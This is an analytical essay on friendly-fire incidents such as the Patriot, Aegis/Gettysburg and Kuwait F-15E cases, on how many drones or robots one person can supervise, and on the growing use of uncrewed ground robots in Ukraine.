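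The Defense Science Board also criticised the automatic operation of Patriot, but put more weight on faulty equipment. The coded transponder system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships could not reliably match what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". The board recommended fixing the transponders, setting safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control.

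Outside experts disagreed about how much to change. Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, told SpaceNews that operators could have more say without losing much time. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, worried that reforms might slow future operations and said Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives in Iraq.

The Army later added checks on firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 training had not become much longer, and Hawley reported that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

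### Aegis and the *Gettysburg*

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships, can also fire automatically unless a person stops it, but the Navy gives people a larger role in operating it. According to Kahn and colleagues, several sailors work to identify each radar contact, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the transponder equipment might be faulty.

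This practice has not prevented disasters. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, under great stress and fighting Iranian boats at the same time, reported a military aircraft that was descending.

In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s that were returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation. The ships had spent hours defending themselves against drones and missiles from the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen. The crew of the first jet thought the *Gettysburg*'s missile was aimed at a drone they had been looking for, until the missile turned towards them. They ejected just before it exploded. A second missile passed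 one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

The *Gettysburg*'s crew wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and that the transponder equipment and Link 16, the network through which ships and jets share their positions, were working. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. By one account in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

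The investigators held the captain responsible for the decision to fire, so no machine fired by itself. But his crew relied on machines to show them what was in the sky and didn't know which ones had failed. Sailors can't know when to distrust a display unless somebody tells them what is broken.

The *Gettysburg* had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group, and sailors not challenging the decision forcefully enough. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and introduced 15 training measures.

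### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, the day after the Port Shuaiba strike, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", without saying whether the missiles came from the ground or from another aircraft. Many people suspected a Patriot battery, and New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* described this as the general consensus.

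The evidence soon suggested that a human pilot had shot down the jets. People familiar with the case told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites Wall Street Journal sources who said that a single F/A-18 may have fired three missiles as Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. All six crew members survived, which suggests that the missiles were small heat-seekers fired from behind. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes a video, not yet authenticated, of an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E.

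In May, *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (Air Force Times, 2026) stated as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets. In June, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) still called the single-fighter account uncorroborated. The October update of *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) says only that friendly fire destroyed the jets. No final findings were public by early December, so the Kuwaiti pilot's role is likely but not officially confirmed.

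Nobody has explained the mistake. Both types carry identification transponders, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), but it is unclear whether the Americans had theirs switched on. A pilot at close range would be unlikely to confuse an F-15E with a Shahed, which is propeller-driven, much slower and less than a fifth as long. He might have taken it for an Iranian fighter. Iranian crewed aircraft were a danger that week, and a Qatari pilot shot down two of them.

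A former F/A-18 pilot told The War Zone that he could imagine one accidental launch but not three. He wondered whether a ground controller had misdirected the Kuwaiti pilot, who then saw what he expected to see, but he found even that hard to believe. Iranian pilots later claimed that their low-level raid on an American camp in Kuwait had caused the confusion. They have an obvious reason to boast, and they dated the raid to the second day of the war, the day before the F-15Es went down.

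If the reports are right, a person with a clear view made this mistake, and no automatic weapon chose the target. That is good evidence against the claim that automation is the main cause of friendly fire, and the early suspicion of a Patriot shows how easily people blame automation. But one case can't show whether people or software make more mistakes. To compare them, investigators would also need to know how often each had correctly held fire. Machines may also have contributed in Kuwait, for example through a faulty transponder or a misleading radar picture on the ground.

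A similar loss followed on 4 December, when an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" after Iranian drone and missile attacks. The pilot ejected and is in good condition. It is unclear whether a weapon hit the jet.

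An American official told CNN that near misses of this kind are common in the strait, because pilots have to fly close to drones and missiles to stop them and then find it "hard to tell what's what" (The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing*). Drones can therefore endanger aircrew without hitting an aircraft, by drawing armed and nervous people into the same airspace.

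### Drones lost to their own side

Soldiers in Ukraine often fire at any drone they can't identify, and they have good reason to. Let *p* be the chance that a drone is hostile, *H* the harm if a hostile one gets through, and *F* the harm of shooting down a friendly one. Firing does less harm on average than waiting when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*)

If letting a hostile drone through would do 99 times as much harm as shooting down a friendly one, a soldier should fire at an unidentified drone whenever the chance that it is hostile is above 1 per cent. Losing a friendly $500 drone matters far less than losing a soldier, so the real threshold may be even lower. But shooting down a friendly jet with two people aboard would do far more harm than letting a single enemy drone hit an empty warehouse, so in that case an air-defence crew should be almost certain the target is hostile before it fires.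 Problems arise when one crew has to make both kinds of decision on the same night.

Armies also lose drones to their own jammers. Units can agree on frequencies and times for jamming, but a soldier who hears a drone coming will switch the jammer on regardless. Neither Ukraine nor Russia publishes how many drones it loses this way. If Ukraine lost 2 per cent of the 200,000 or more drones it uses each month, that would be at least 4,000 drones, worth about $2 million at $500 each. An army can bear that cost more easily than it can persuade frightened soldiers to wait.

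Forces also shoot down their own drones on purpose. In May 2023 Ukrainian air defences destroyed a Ukrainian Bayraktar over central Kyiv after its operators lost control of it. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down a large Russian combat drone, the S-70, over Ukrainian-held territory, apparently for the same reason. Ukraine still recovered the wreckage.

The reverse problem, drones attacking their own side's soldiers, is harder to measure. Infiltrators have mixed the two armies together, so an operator can't treat everyone beyond the front as an enemy. There are reports of Russian drones hitting Russian infiltrators. These are plausible because an operator who sees two men in a ruin may not know that another unit sent them there. No reliable count exists, and each army has reason to hide such deaths and to exaggerate the enemy's.

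Soldiers wear coloured tape and mark their vehicles with painted symbols, but the enemy can copy both, and mud or netting can cover them. A vehicle's shape is also an unreliable guide. Bohdanov's T-72 near Kharkiv is a Russian tank with a Ukrainian crew, so software trained to recognise Russian tanks could easily identify it as a target.

Ukraine's UA DroneID is meant to let troops recognise their own drones electronically. Such a system helps only if most friendly drones carry it and the people operating guns and jammers can receive its signal. At an illustrative $50 per drone, fitting 200,000 drones a month would cost $10 million, enough to buy 20,000 more FPV drones. The enemy may capture a device and copy its signal, so the codes have to change often. A jammer can also block the signal, leaving troops unable to tell a friendly drone from an unknown one.

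Identifying drones also does not stop them from attacking friendly infantry. To prevent that, soldiers would have to carry beacons or constantly report their positions, and the drone or its operator would have to receive the information in time. A beacon that a friendly drone can detect from a kilometre away might also lead an enemy drone to the soldier carrying it.

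## How many machines a person can supervise in combat

An operator who steers one drone may have time to check a person on the screen against a map of friendly positions. If the same operator supervises 20 drones, each gets, on average, a twentieth of the operator's attention. Armies want such ratios anyway because, with one pilot per drone, a force cannot fly more drones at once than it has pilots on duty.

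### From steering to supervising

Steering a drone by remote control takes all the pilot's attention. Once software can hold a course and avoid obstacles, the pilot becomes a supervisor who assigns tasks, watches for trouble, approves actions the software may not take alone, and rescues machines that are lost or stuck.

Better software makes it much easier to assign tasks to drones and watch them. It helps less with approving strikes, because a person needs about as long to judge a target however well the drone flies. Rescuing drones is the hardest job to plan for, since the enemy often decides when a rescue is needed.

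### The standard estimate

The usual estimate comes from two computer scientists, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). They called the number of robots that one person can run "fan-out":

machines per person = *NT*/*IT* + 1

Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a machine works acceptably without attention. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again. After helping one machine, the supervisor has *NT* minutes before it needs help again, enough to help *NT*/*IT* others.

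If a drone can fly alone for 4 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, one person can supervise five. If the enemy starts jamming satellite navigation and each drone needs correcting after only 1 minute alone, the number falls to two. An FPV drone under manual control needs almost constant attention, so each one needs its own pilot.

A longer neglect time isn't always better. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen it just by making the robot slower. In combat, a slower drone is easier to shoot down.

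Supervising as many drones as the formula allows would also keep a person busy every minute. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people who were busy more than 70 per cent of the time performed much worse. Staying below that limit reduces the number of drones one person can supervise from five to three, or from two to one under jamming.

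Researchers still use the estimate. *FleetScape* (2026) applied it to a fleet of inspection drones, each of which needed a pilot's attention about every 263 seconds. About half of these interventions were take-offs that took about 5 seconds, and the others took 38 to 51 seconds. Those figures imply a limit of roughly 9 to 12 drones per pilot when nobody is attacking the drones.

### When every machine needs help at once

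The formula assumes that only one machine needs help at a time, and that the supervisor responds immediately and always turns to the right machine. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) states that these assumptions cannot hold.

A person supervising several machines can have a low average workload and still fail to cope when many need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a single robot needed human help while learning tasks such as handling a test tube. It estimated that ten such robots would take up between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of one person's time, depending on the task, but warned that these averages do not limit how many alerts could arrive at the same time.

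At the highest of those loads, each robot needs help about 3 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, two or more of the ten need help at once only about 4 per cent of the time. But a jammer that covers the whole area makes them likely to fail together. If five drones each need a minute of help at once, the average wait is 2 minutes and the last drone waits 4. A drone drifting towards enemy guns may be shot down before the supervisor reaches it.

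Later versions of the formula therefore add the waiting time, *WT*:

machines per person = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1

| Situation | *NT* (minutes) | *IT* (minutes) | *WT* (minutes) | Machines per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, no waiting | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Quiet, short waits | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Enemy action, no waiting | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Enemy action, longer waits | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.3, so in practice 1 |

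Machines wait partly because the supervisor is busy with another one, and partly because the supervisor hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell tested how much each cause matters by having twelve people, most of them officers or trainee officers, each supervise four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. Each person flew two half-hour missions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Three people used each of four displays, which ranged from a plain table to one whose software armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds.

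Including the time drones spent waiting for a person cut the predicted number of drones per person by 36 to 67 per cent, and the smallest cut came with the most automated display. Problems that people had not noticed caused 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier mission and 72 per cent in the harder one. Some people forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a danger area. Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages mean little, but it is plausible that people fail to notice trouble when they are watching several machines.

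Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that vehicles waited longer for help when their operator was busier, so adding a drone delays help to all the others.

A sudden change in the number of machines is also hard on the people supervising them. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of simulated swarms. One drone vanished in each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight reduced it, and several volunteers described feeling stressed or panicked.

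Software could easily report a missing drone, so the task isn't realistic. But such jumps in the number of drones one person supervises could well happen in combat. If two supervisors have 12 drones each and one has to run for cover, the other suddenly has 24.

### One commander, more than 100 robots

The most impressive ratios of machines to supervisors come from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Its teams sent swarms of small aircraft and ground robots through mock towns at American military training sites. One team, which included Julie Adams, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, had a "swarm commander" who wore a virtual reality headset. The commander directed the machines with "plays", ready-made group manoeuvres that the commander could adjust slightly, as a quarterback does in American football.

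During the final exercise, over about ten days, the commander had more than 100 vehicles out at once. Adams asked for ratings of workload, stress and fatigue every 10 minutes, and body sensors provided a separate estimate of workload. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports that this estimate crossed the overload threshold "frequently" but the commander still completed the missions. Adams says in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that the overloads typically lasted three to five minutes, for example on a day when the wind reached 29 miles (47 kilometres) an hour.

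Another OFFSET team, led by the defence company Northrop Grumman, reported a higher number. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes one user controlling 174 machines in November 2021, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

The team's entire fleet for the programme's final exercise was 183 vehicles, 44 on the ground and 139 in the air, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* says that the researchers deployed up to 250 vehicles simultaneously, but *Congestion Analysis* gives 250 as the goal. The larger figure may include simulated vehicles.

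The standard estimate fits these trials if it counts groups rather than individual machines. If each interaction takes 30 seconds, a person who attends to 100 machines one by one can return to each only after about 50 minutes, and the batteries on small drones last about 20. The commander could manage because each play went to many vehicles. With five groups of 20, each group has to work alone for only 2 minutes. But if the machines in a group stop behaving alike, for instance because half of them have lost their links, the commander may have to deal with them one at a time again.

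The ratio of one to 100 also leaves out the people on the ground. Keeping a drone in one position for three hours takes nine batteries that last 20 minutes each. Adams's team wrote software that sent a replacement before a drone's battery ran out, but someone still had to change the batteries.

The trials are good evidence that a trained person can direct a large swarm through a town for hours, but weaker evidence that a person could do so in combat. Wind and lost connections caused problems in the exercise, and a competent enemy would try to cause similar problems all at once, during one of the five-minute overloads.

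### Clearing a path at Fort Bragg

In August 2026, the US Army tested uncrewed systems on one of the most dangerous jobs in land warfare, opening a path through mines and obstacles that the enemy is watching. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the trial at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. Soldiers planned routes for Bumblebee V2 drones and flew them. The Army also brought autonomous trucks, robots carrying breaching equipment, drone swarms, mine detectors and a turret for shooting down drones. The turret could fire only with a person's authorisation.

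The trial shows which jobs the Army wants to give to machines. It was run to collect feedback from soldiers and companies, so it can't establish how many machines one soldier can supervise. A mixed force like this one is probably harder to supervise than a swarm of similar drones because, as Nehme and Cummings explain, people lose time whenever they switch from one kind of task to another.

Oliverio also reports that two retired soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, argue that autonomy will matter when an army has enough machines to change how a whole brigade fights. A brigade with 500 machines would need 100 supervisors on duty if each could handle five. If enemy action meant each could handle only two, the brigade would need 250, all trained and ready before the attack began.

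In July the Army chose four companies to build prototypes that can breach minefields while their operators stay out of sight, and it plans to assess the unit in early 2027. On 1 October its acting secretary ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. The command is supposed to put equipment into service by fiscal year 2028 for several jobs, including breaching and crewed-uncrewed teaming.

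### Helicopters, fighters and their drones

The Army's record with helicopters gives reason to doubt that schedule. Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons involved, traces the effort to Iraq in 2006, when a task force called ODIN paired Apache attack helicopters with drones. The brigade's commander said the success rate of missions rose from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. If so, the failure rate fell by up to three-quarters. The figures are the commander's own, and because the deployment was not an experiment, other improvements may explain part of the gain.

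The Army took eight more years to start pairing Apaches with RQ-7 Shadow drones under one command, and it did so mainly to fill the gap left by retiring its old scout helicopters. A Shadow could find targets for an Apache, and the Apache's crew could take control of the drone. But the Shadow was already becoming obsolete, and some units left theirs at home when they went to war. The Army still kept the programme until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

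Steckler blames a culture that treated drones as accessories for helicopter pilots and rewarded officers who reported success. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre argued against buying many more drones because "you start taking away from manned platforms". Steckler's own squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to pairing drones with helicopters. He has reason to be frustrated, but his account is more believable because it reflects badly on a programme he took part in.

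Air forces are trying something similar with jets. In October 2025 the pilot of an American F-22 fighter used a cockpit tablet to direct an uncrewed MQ-20 jet over Nevada. In December 2025 an uncrewed MQ-28 Ghost Bat shot down a target drone over Australia while flying with a crewed fighter, which supplied targeting data. The crew of a radar aircraft authorised the shot.

Both tests centred on a single uncrewed aircraft, so they provide little evidence of how many a pilot could supervise in a fight. Pilots also have to fly their own aircraft. If only a quarter of a pilot's time is free, the pilot can supervise one drone instead of the five in the first example, and can't properly supervise even one under enemy action. Having the crew of a radar aircraft further back give the approval, as the Australians did, avoids part of this problem but requires another link that the enemy can jam.

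### Trusting a machine the right amount

Soldiers should calibrate their trust in a machine to how well it performs in the present conditions. A drone may deserve a lot of trust in clear weather and very little in smoke.

Poor calibration also reduces how many machines a person can usefully supervise. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. In a study that tested this idea, the two most common older formulas overestimated the number of robots a person could run. The more a supervisor misjudged the robots' ability, the further the number they actually ran fell below what was possible.

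If a drone can work alone for 4 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, a supervisor who judges this correctly can run five drones, with an average of four working properly at any time. A nervous supervisor who checks each drone after 1 minute can run only two. An overconfident supervisor who leaves each drone for 9 minutes can run ten, but in every 10 minutes each drone spends 5 in trouble and 1 being helped. On average only four of the ten are working properly, the same number as with five drones.

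Engineers use "misuse" to mean relying on a machine too much and "disuse" to mean relying on it too little. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) uses an invented example to illustrate how one flaw can cause either. Software recommends a landing order that an air traffic controller can't make sense of in the time available. After a few such cases, the controller may start ignoring the software or following its advice without understanding it.

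The evidence for over-reliance is much better, and includes the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one display warned of busy periods ahead and suggested ways to rearrange the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and in the harder mission they did worse than people whose display gave no advice. They over-relied on the computer by giving its advice more attention than it was worth, rather than by blindly obeying a wrong recommendation.

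Under-use is harder to prove, because leaving a machine behind may be the right decision. The Apache units that went to war without their Shadows may not have been under-using them, since one company commander explained that his unit had more reliable reconnaissance drones available. The crews seem to have trusted the Shadow about as much as it deserved. The Army's leaders relied on it too much, partly because few people told them how badly it was performing.

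Reliability is also only part of what people mean by trust. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) borrows a distinction between performance trust, the belief that something is capable and reliable, and moral trust, the belief that it is sincere and ethical. A targeting system might hit enemy vehicles almost every time but never take account of the civilians standing next to them. Wood suggests that an infantry unit in a major war might trust such a system, while peacekeepers would not.

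### Control, command or handling

The best-known standard for how people should direct such weapons is meaningful human control. In Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's influential 2015 account, people must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon and know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether an attack is lawful. Engineers must also have designed and tested the weapon properly, and its operators must be properly trained.

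If meaningful control requires a person to approve every attack, the number of supervisors limits the size of a swarm. If each of 100 drones finds a possible target every 10 minutes, one person would have to make 600 decisions an hour, or one every 6 seconds. Allowing 30 seconds per decision would take five people working without a break. An army could instead let the drones attack unless a supervisor objects, but if 20 requests arrive together and the supervisor has 30 seconds to veto them, that leaves 1.5 seconds for each. The supervisor would formally be on the loop but would have too little time to judge the targets.

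In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the idea of control assumes machines with little autonomy and supervisors who micromanage them. They want armies to treat advanced machines more like junior officers. In mission command, a philosophy that goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, a commander explains the purpose of an operation and sets its limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. The commander remains responsible for the result.

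This objection is strong against requiring a person to approve each shot, but weaker against Horowitz and Scharre's version. A commander who knows an area well and sends drones there for ten minutes to attack one type of target could be making the informed decision they ask for.

Mission command also depends on subordinates who understand why they received an order. A lieutenant who reaches a bridge and finds it crowded with refugees knows that the plan no longer fits. A drone will recognise that only if its designers prepared it for such a case. Hepworth and colleagues partly concede this by answering "Yes and No" to the question of whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. A commander also needs to follow the operation, which is impossible once the enemy has cut the link.

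Some AI systems are opaque, meaning that people can't fully see why they act as they do. Wood compares them to dogs. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasoning either, yet soldiers and police officers work safely with dogs because they train with each one and learn what it does under stress. Wood proposes that people who use opaque weapons should see themselves as handlers. The handler decides when to release the machine and is responsible for what follows, so nobody can blame the machine. Wood accepts that machines differ from animals in many ways and offers the comparison as a starting point. The eventual aim is to treat the systems as collaborators.

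The proposal is attractive because it requires operators to have experience with a machine before using it, but this is hard to achieve with large numbers of machines. A dog handler usually works with one dog, and nobody could know 100 robots of different types as well as a handler knows that dog. Identical drones make this easier because what a handler learns about one applies to the rest. But handlers learn less from one-way attack drones because they don't come back.

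Software can also change much faster than a dog, since an update can alter how a whole fleet behaves overnight. An army that wanted experienced handlers would have to give them time to practise with each important update. In the meantime, they would be fighting with older software that the enemy may already know how to fool.

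## What machines take over from soldiers, and who stays exposed

Ground robots in Ukraine mostly carry supplies. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of them, about 95 per cent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 per cent are combat. Each robot keeps some soldiers out of the kill zone, but others still have to steer, load and repair it, and both armies now hunt those soldiers.

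### Supply

Trucks can take ammunition, food and water to distribution points in the rear. From there, troops used to move each load by pickup, then by motorcycle or all-terrain vehicle, and finally on foot. Robots now cover much of this last stretch. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots moved 30 tonnes in January 2025 and 300 tonnes a year later. Soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each would need 15,000 trips to move 300 tonnes.

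The Third Army Corps, to which the brigade belongs, says its robots carried 4,500 tonnes in just over 18,000 missions during its first year (Kohanets, *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers*). That is about 250 kilograms per mission. The corps also says it operates half of the ground robots in Ukraine's armed forces, so its experience is far from typical.

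Ukraine's defence ministry counted 7,511 ground-robot supply and evacuation missions nationwide in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, when the average was about 1,000 a day. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports that units log each successful mission and earn points to spend on equipment. The growth is too large to come from the points, but the figures include only successful missions, so they can't show how often robots fail.

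Ground robots often fail. One Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions they fail to reach their destination four times out of five, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. At that rate, a delivery takes five attempts on average. The head of Tencore, which makes the TerMIT robot, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day. If each cost as much as a TerMIT, the brigade was losing $30,000 to $75,000 a day. Robots have had much less trouble in other sectors. The chief medical officer of the Khartiia Brigade told the Kyiv Independent that robots had moved smoothly through his area until Russian drones began to target them intensely.

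Terrain also stops robots. A glide bomb can blow a crater 5 metres deep in the only road, and a fallen tree may leave no way round. One TerMIT robot spent 88.5 hours on 18 trips, an average of nearly five hours each, although a robot with a top speed of 15 kilometres an hour could cover 20 kilometres in 80 minutes. The operator needs a working video link for most of each trip.

Some losses come from inexperience. Battalion commander Andrei Kushniarou said he had seen operators use the same supply route for half a year, according to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* (2026). The number of units with ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May 2026, and many of these units had nobody to teach them.

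Software may soon make ground robots less dependent on the link to their operators. In November, UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) described a robot that drove nearly 20 kilometres without its operator stepping in. Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional model. This method suits a supply road that a unit uses every night, but Russian scouts look for regular routes.

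Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, set a goal of having robots do all front-line supply, and the government planned to make 50,000 of them in 2026. By mid-May, units had ordered about 3,000 through the ministry's online marketplace and received about 1,000. Units also buy robots directly, so the real total was higher, but probably far behind the plan.

### Evacuation and rescue

Attempts to rescue one wounded soldier can kill or injure several others. CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline* describes a case in which Ukrainians sent an armoured vehicle for a wounded soldier, and a drone hit it and killed the driver. Six more soldiers were injured in later attempts to reach the same man.

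Robots can make the same repeated attempts without those deaths. In autumn 2025 Ukraine's 1st Separate Medical Battalion tried seven times to rescue a soldier who had lain wounded for 33 days in a Russian-controlled settlement. It lost six robots, four of them borrowed from neighbouring units, before the seventh succeeded (Haladei, 2025, *Ground drone evacuates wounded soldier despite mine blast and UAV strike*). If one attempt in five succeeds, about a quarter of rescues will need seven or more. Six robots at TerMIT prices cost $90,000, which most armies would pay to save a soldier's life.

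Robots carry out only 0.25 to 0.3 per cent of medical evacuations at the front, according to Colonel Ihor Plis of Ukraine's Medical Forces Command in Glavcom's *Яку частку медичних евакуацій на фронті забезпечують роботи?* (2026). Fellow soldiers carry the other wounded or drive them out by armoured vehicle, car, quad bike or motorcycle.

His figure is hard to reconcile with the Third Army Corps's claim to have evacuated more than 600 wounded by robot in a year. If 600 were 0.3 per cent of the total, there would have been 200,000 evacuations, and counting other units' robot rescues would raise that number further. Plis may be counting sick soldiers, or each leg of a journey separately, or the corps may be exaggerating. Even if the true share is several times higher than his, robot evacuation is rare outside a few well-equipped units, where it is routine. The 3rd Assault Brigade, for example,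 says that robots now do all its battlefield evacuations.

The ride is also dangerous. Most models carry the casualty in the open, and some wounded soldiers have had to shoot at drones from the stretcher. Nobody on board can loosen a tourniquet, so a soldier who spends hours on the robot may lose the limb. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to fetch a man from 12 kilometres away, and an FPV drone hit it on the trip, but the man survived.

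A robot rescue also takes more people than the video shows. One specialist plans the route, a medic talks to the casualty by radio, operators watch the link, and engineers stand by for breakdowns. More than 50 people helped bring out three stranded soldiers in spring 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian ground drone rescues three wounded soldiers stranded for month* (2025). Some flew bombers and scout drones or ran jammers to protect the robot.

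Air forces face the same problem on a much larger scale. An American F-15E went down under fire over Iran on the night of 2 April 2026. CSIS reports that rescuing its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. Many of the aircraft were probably tankers and escorts that stayed well away from the crash site, but some crews must have risked being shot down.

CSIS uses the case to argue for sending machines to the most dangerous places. An air force that loses a drone can leave it behind. Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 shows why the air force might still want to destroy the wreck, but it can do that with a missile. The argument applies only to missions a drone could have flown, and the F-15E's may not have been one.

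### Clearing mines

Mine clearing seems an obvious job for robots, because when a mine destroys one, the army loses only a machine. Ukraine has used robots extensively to lay and clear mines, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026). There are no good public figures on how much ground the robots have cleared or how many mines they miss.

Mine clearance is a small part of what robots do. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, supply, evacuation and combat account for about 97 per cent of their tasks, which leaves roughly 3 per cent for mines and everything else. A missed mine matters more than a missed delivery, because soldiers may later walk over the ground believing it is safe.

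### Attacks without infantry

In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade used dozens of ground robots and FPV drones in the first documented attack by machines alone, near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. Some robots cleared mines and others fired machine guns, while drones attacked from above. Russian FPV drones then attacked the robots, and the operators drove the surviving ones back to Ukrainian lines.

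Ukrainian infantry still went in to secure the position. A spokesperson for the brigade told the Wall Street Journal that they found Russian bodies there, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots*.

In April 2026 President Zelensky said that uncrewed machines had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war, without infantry or Ukrainian losses, and that the Russians there had surrendered. He didn't say where or when. His description fits an operation in summer 2025 better than the one near Lyptsi. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a robot unit in the 3rd Assault Brigade, told CNN that his machines took a position that summer without firing a shot, and that two Russians surrendered. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, say his claim of a historic first is hard to corroborate.

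The Lowy Institute puts the first surrender to a ground robot later, in January 2026, when three Russians gave up near Lyman. Which surrender came first matters little, since Russian soldiers had been surrendering to flying drones since 2022. A soldier has few better choices once a drone has found him. These surrenders show that machines can control people who have stopped fighting, which is much easier than clearing a defended trench.

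In July 2026 Ukraine used a drone boat to land an armed robot on the Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of sand on the Black Sea. Ukrainian commandos had raided the same place two years earlier. The robot opened fire after it came ashore, but the brigade that sent it has not said what it hit. The landing suggests that robots can reach such places, but it is weaker evidence of what they can achieve there.

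Fighting is difficult for robots because they have to aim, move and stay connected at once. In Ukrainska Pravda's *The Ukrainian military is set to receive 15,000 combat robots this year* (2025), a Ukrainian soldier said that robot turrets struggled to hit people but were already good at pinning Russians down with machine-gun fire until an FPV drone arrived. RAND adds that infantry can climb, jump and wade over ground that stops wheels and tracks. Turrets have probably improved since 2025, but broken ground still limits where robots can go.

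### Guarding and holding ground

The best-known claim about guarding comes from the Third Army Corps, which said in late 2025 that a single robot with a machine gun had held a position for 45 days. Zinkevych said no soldiers were there with it. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) reports that the robot needed servicing and reloading every 48 hours, which works out to about 22 times in all. Each time, either somebody went out to the robot or it drove back and left the position empty.

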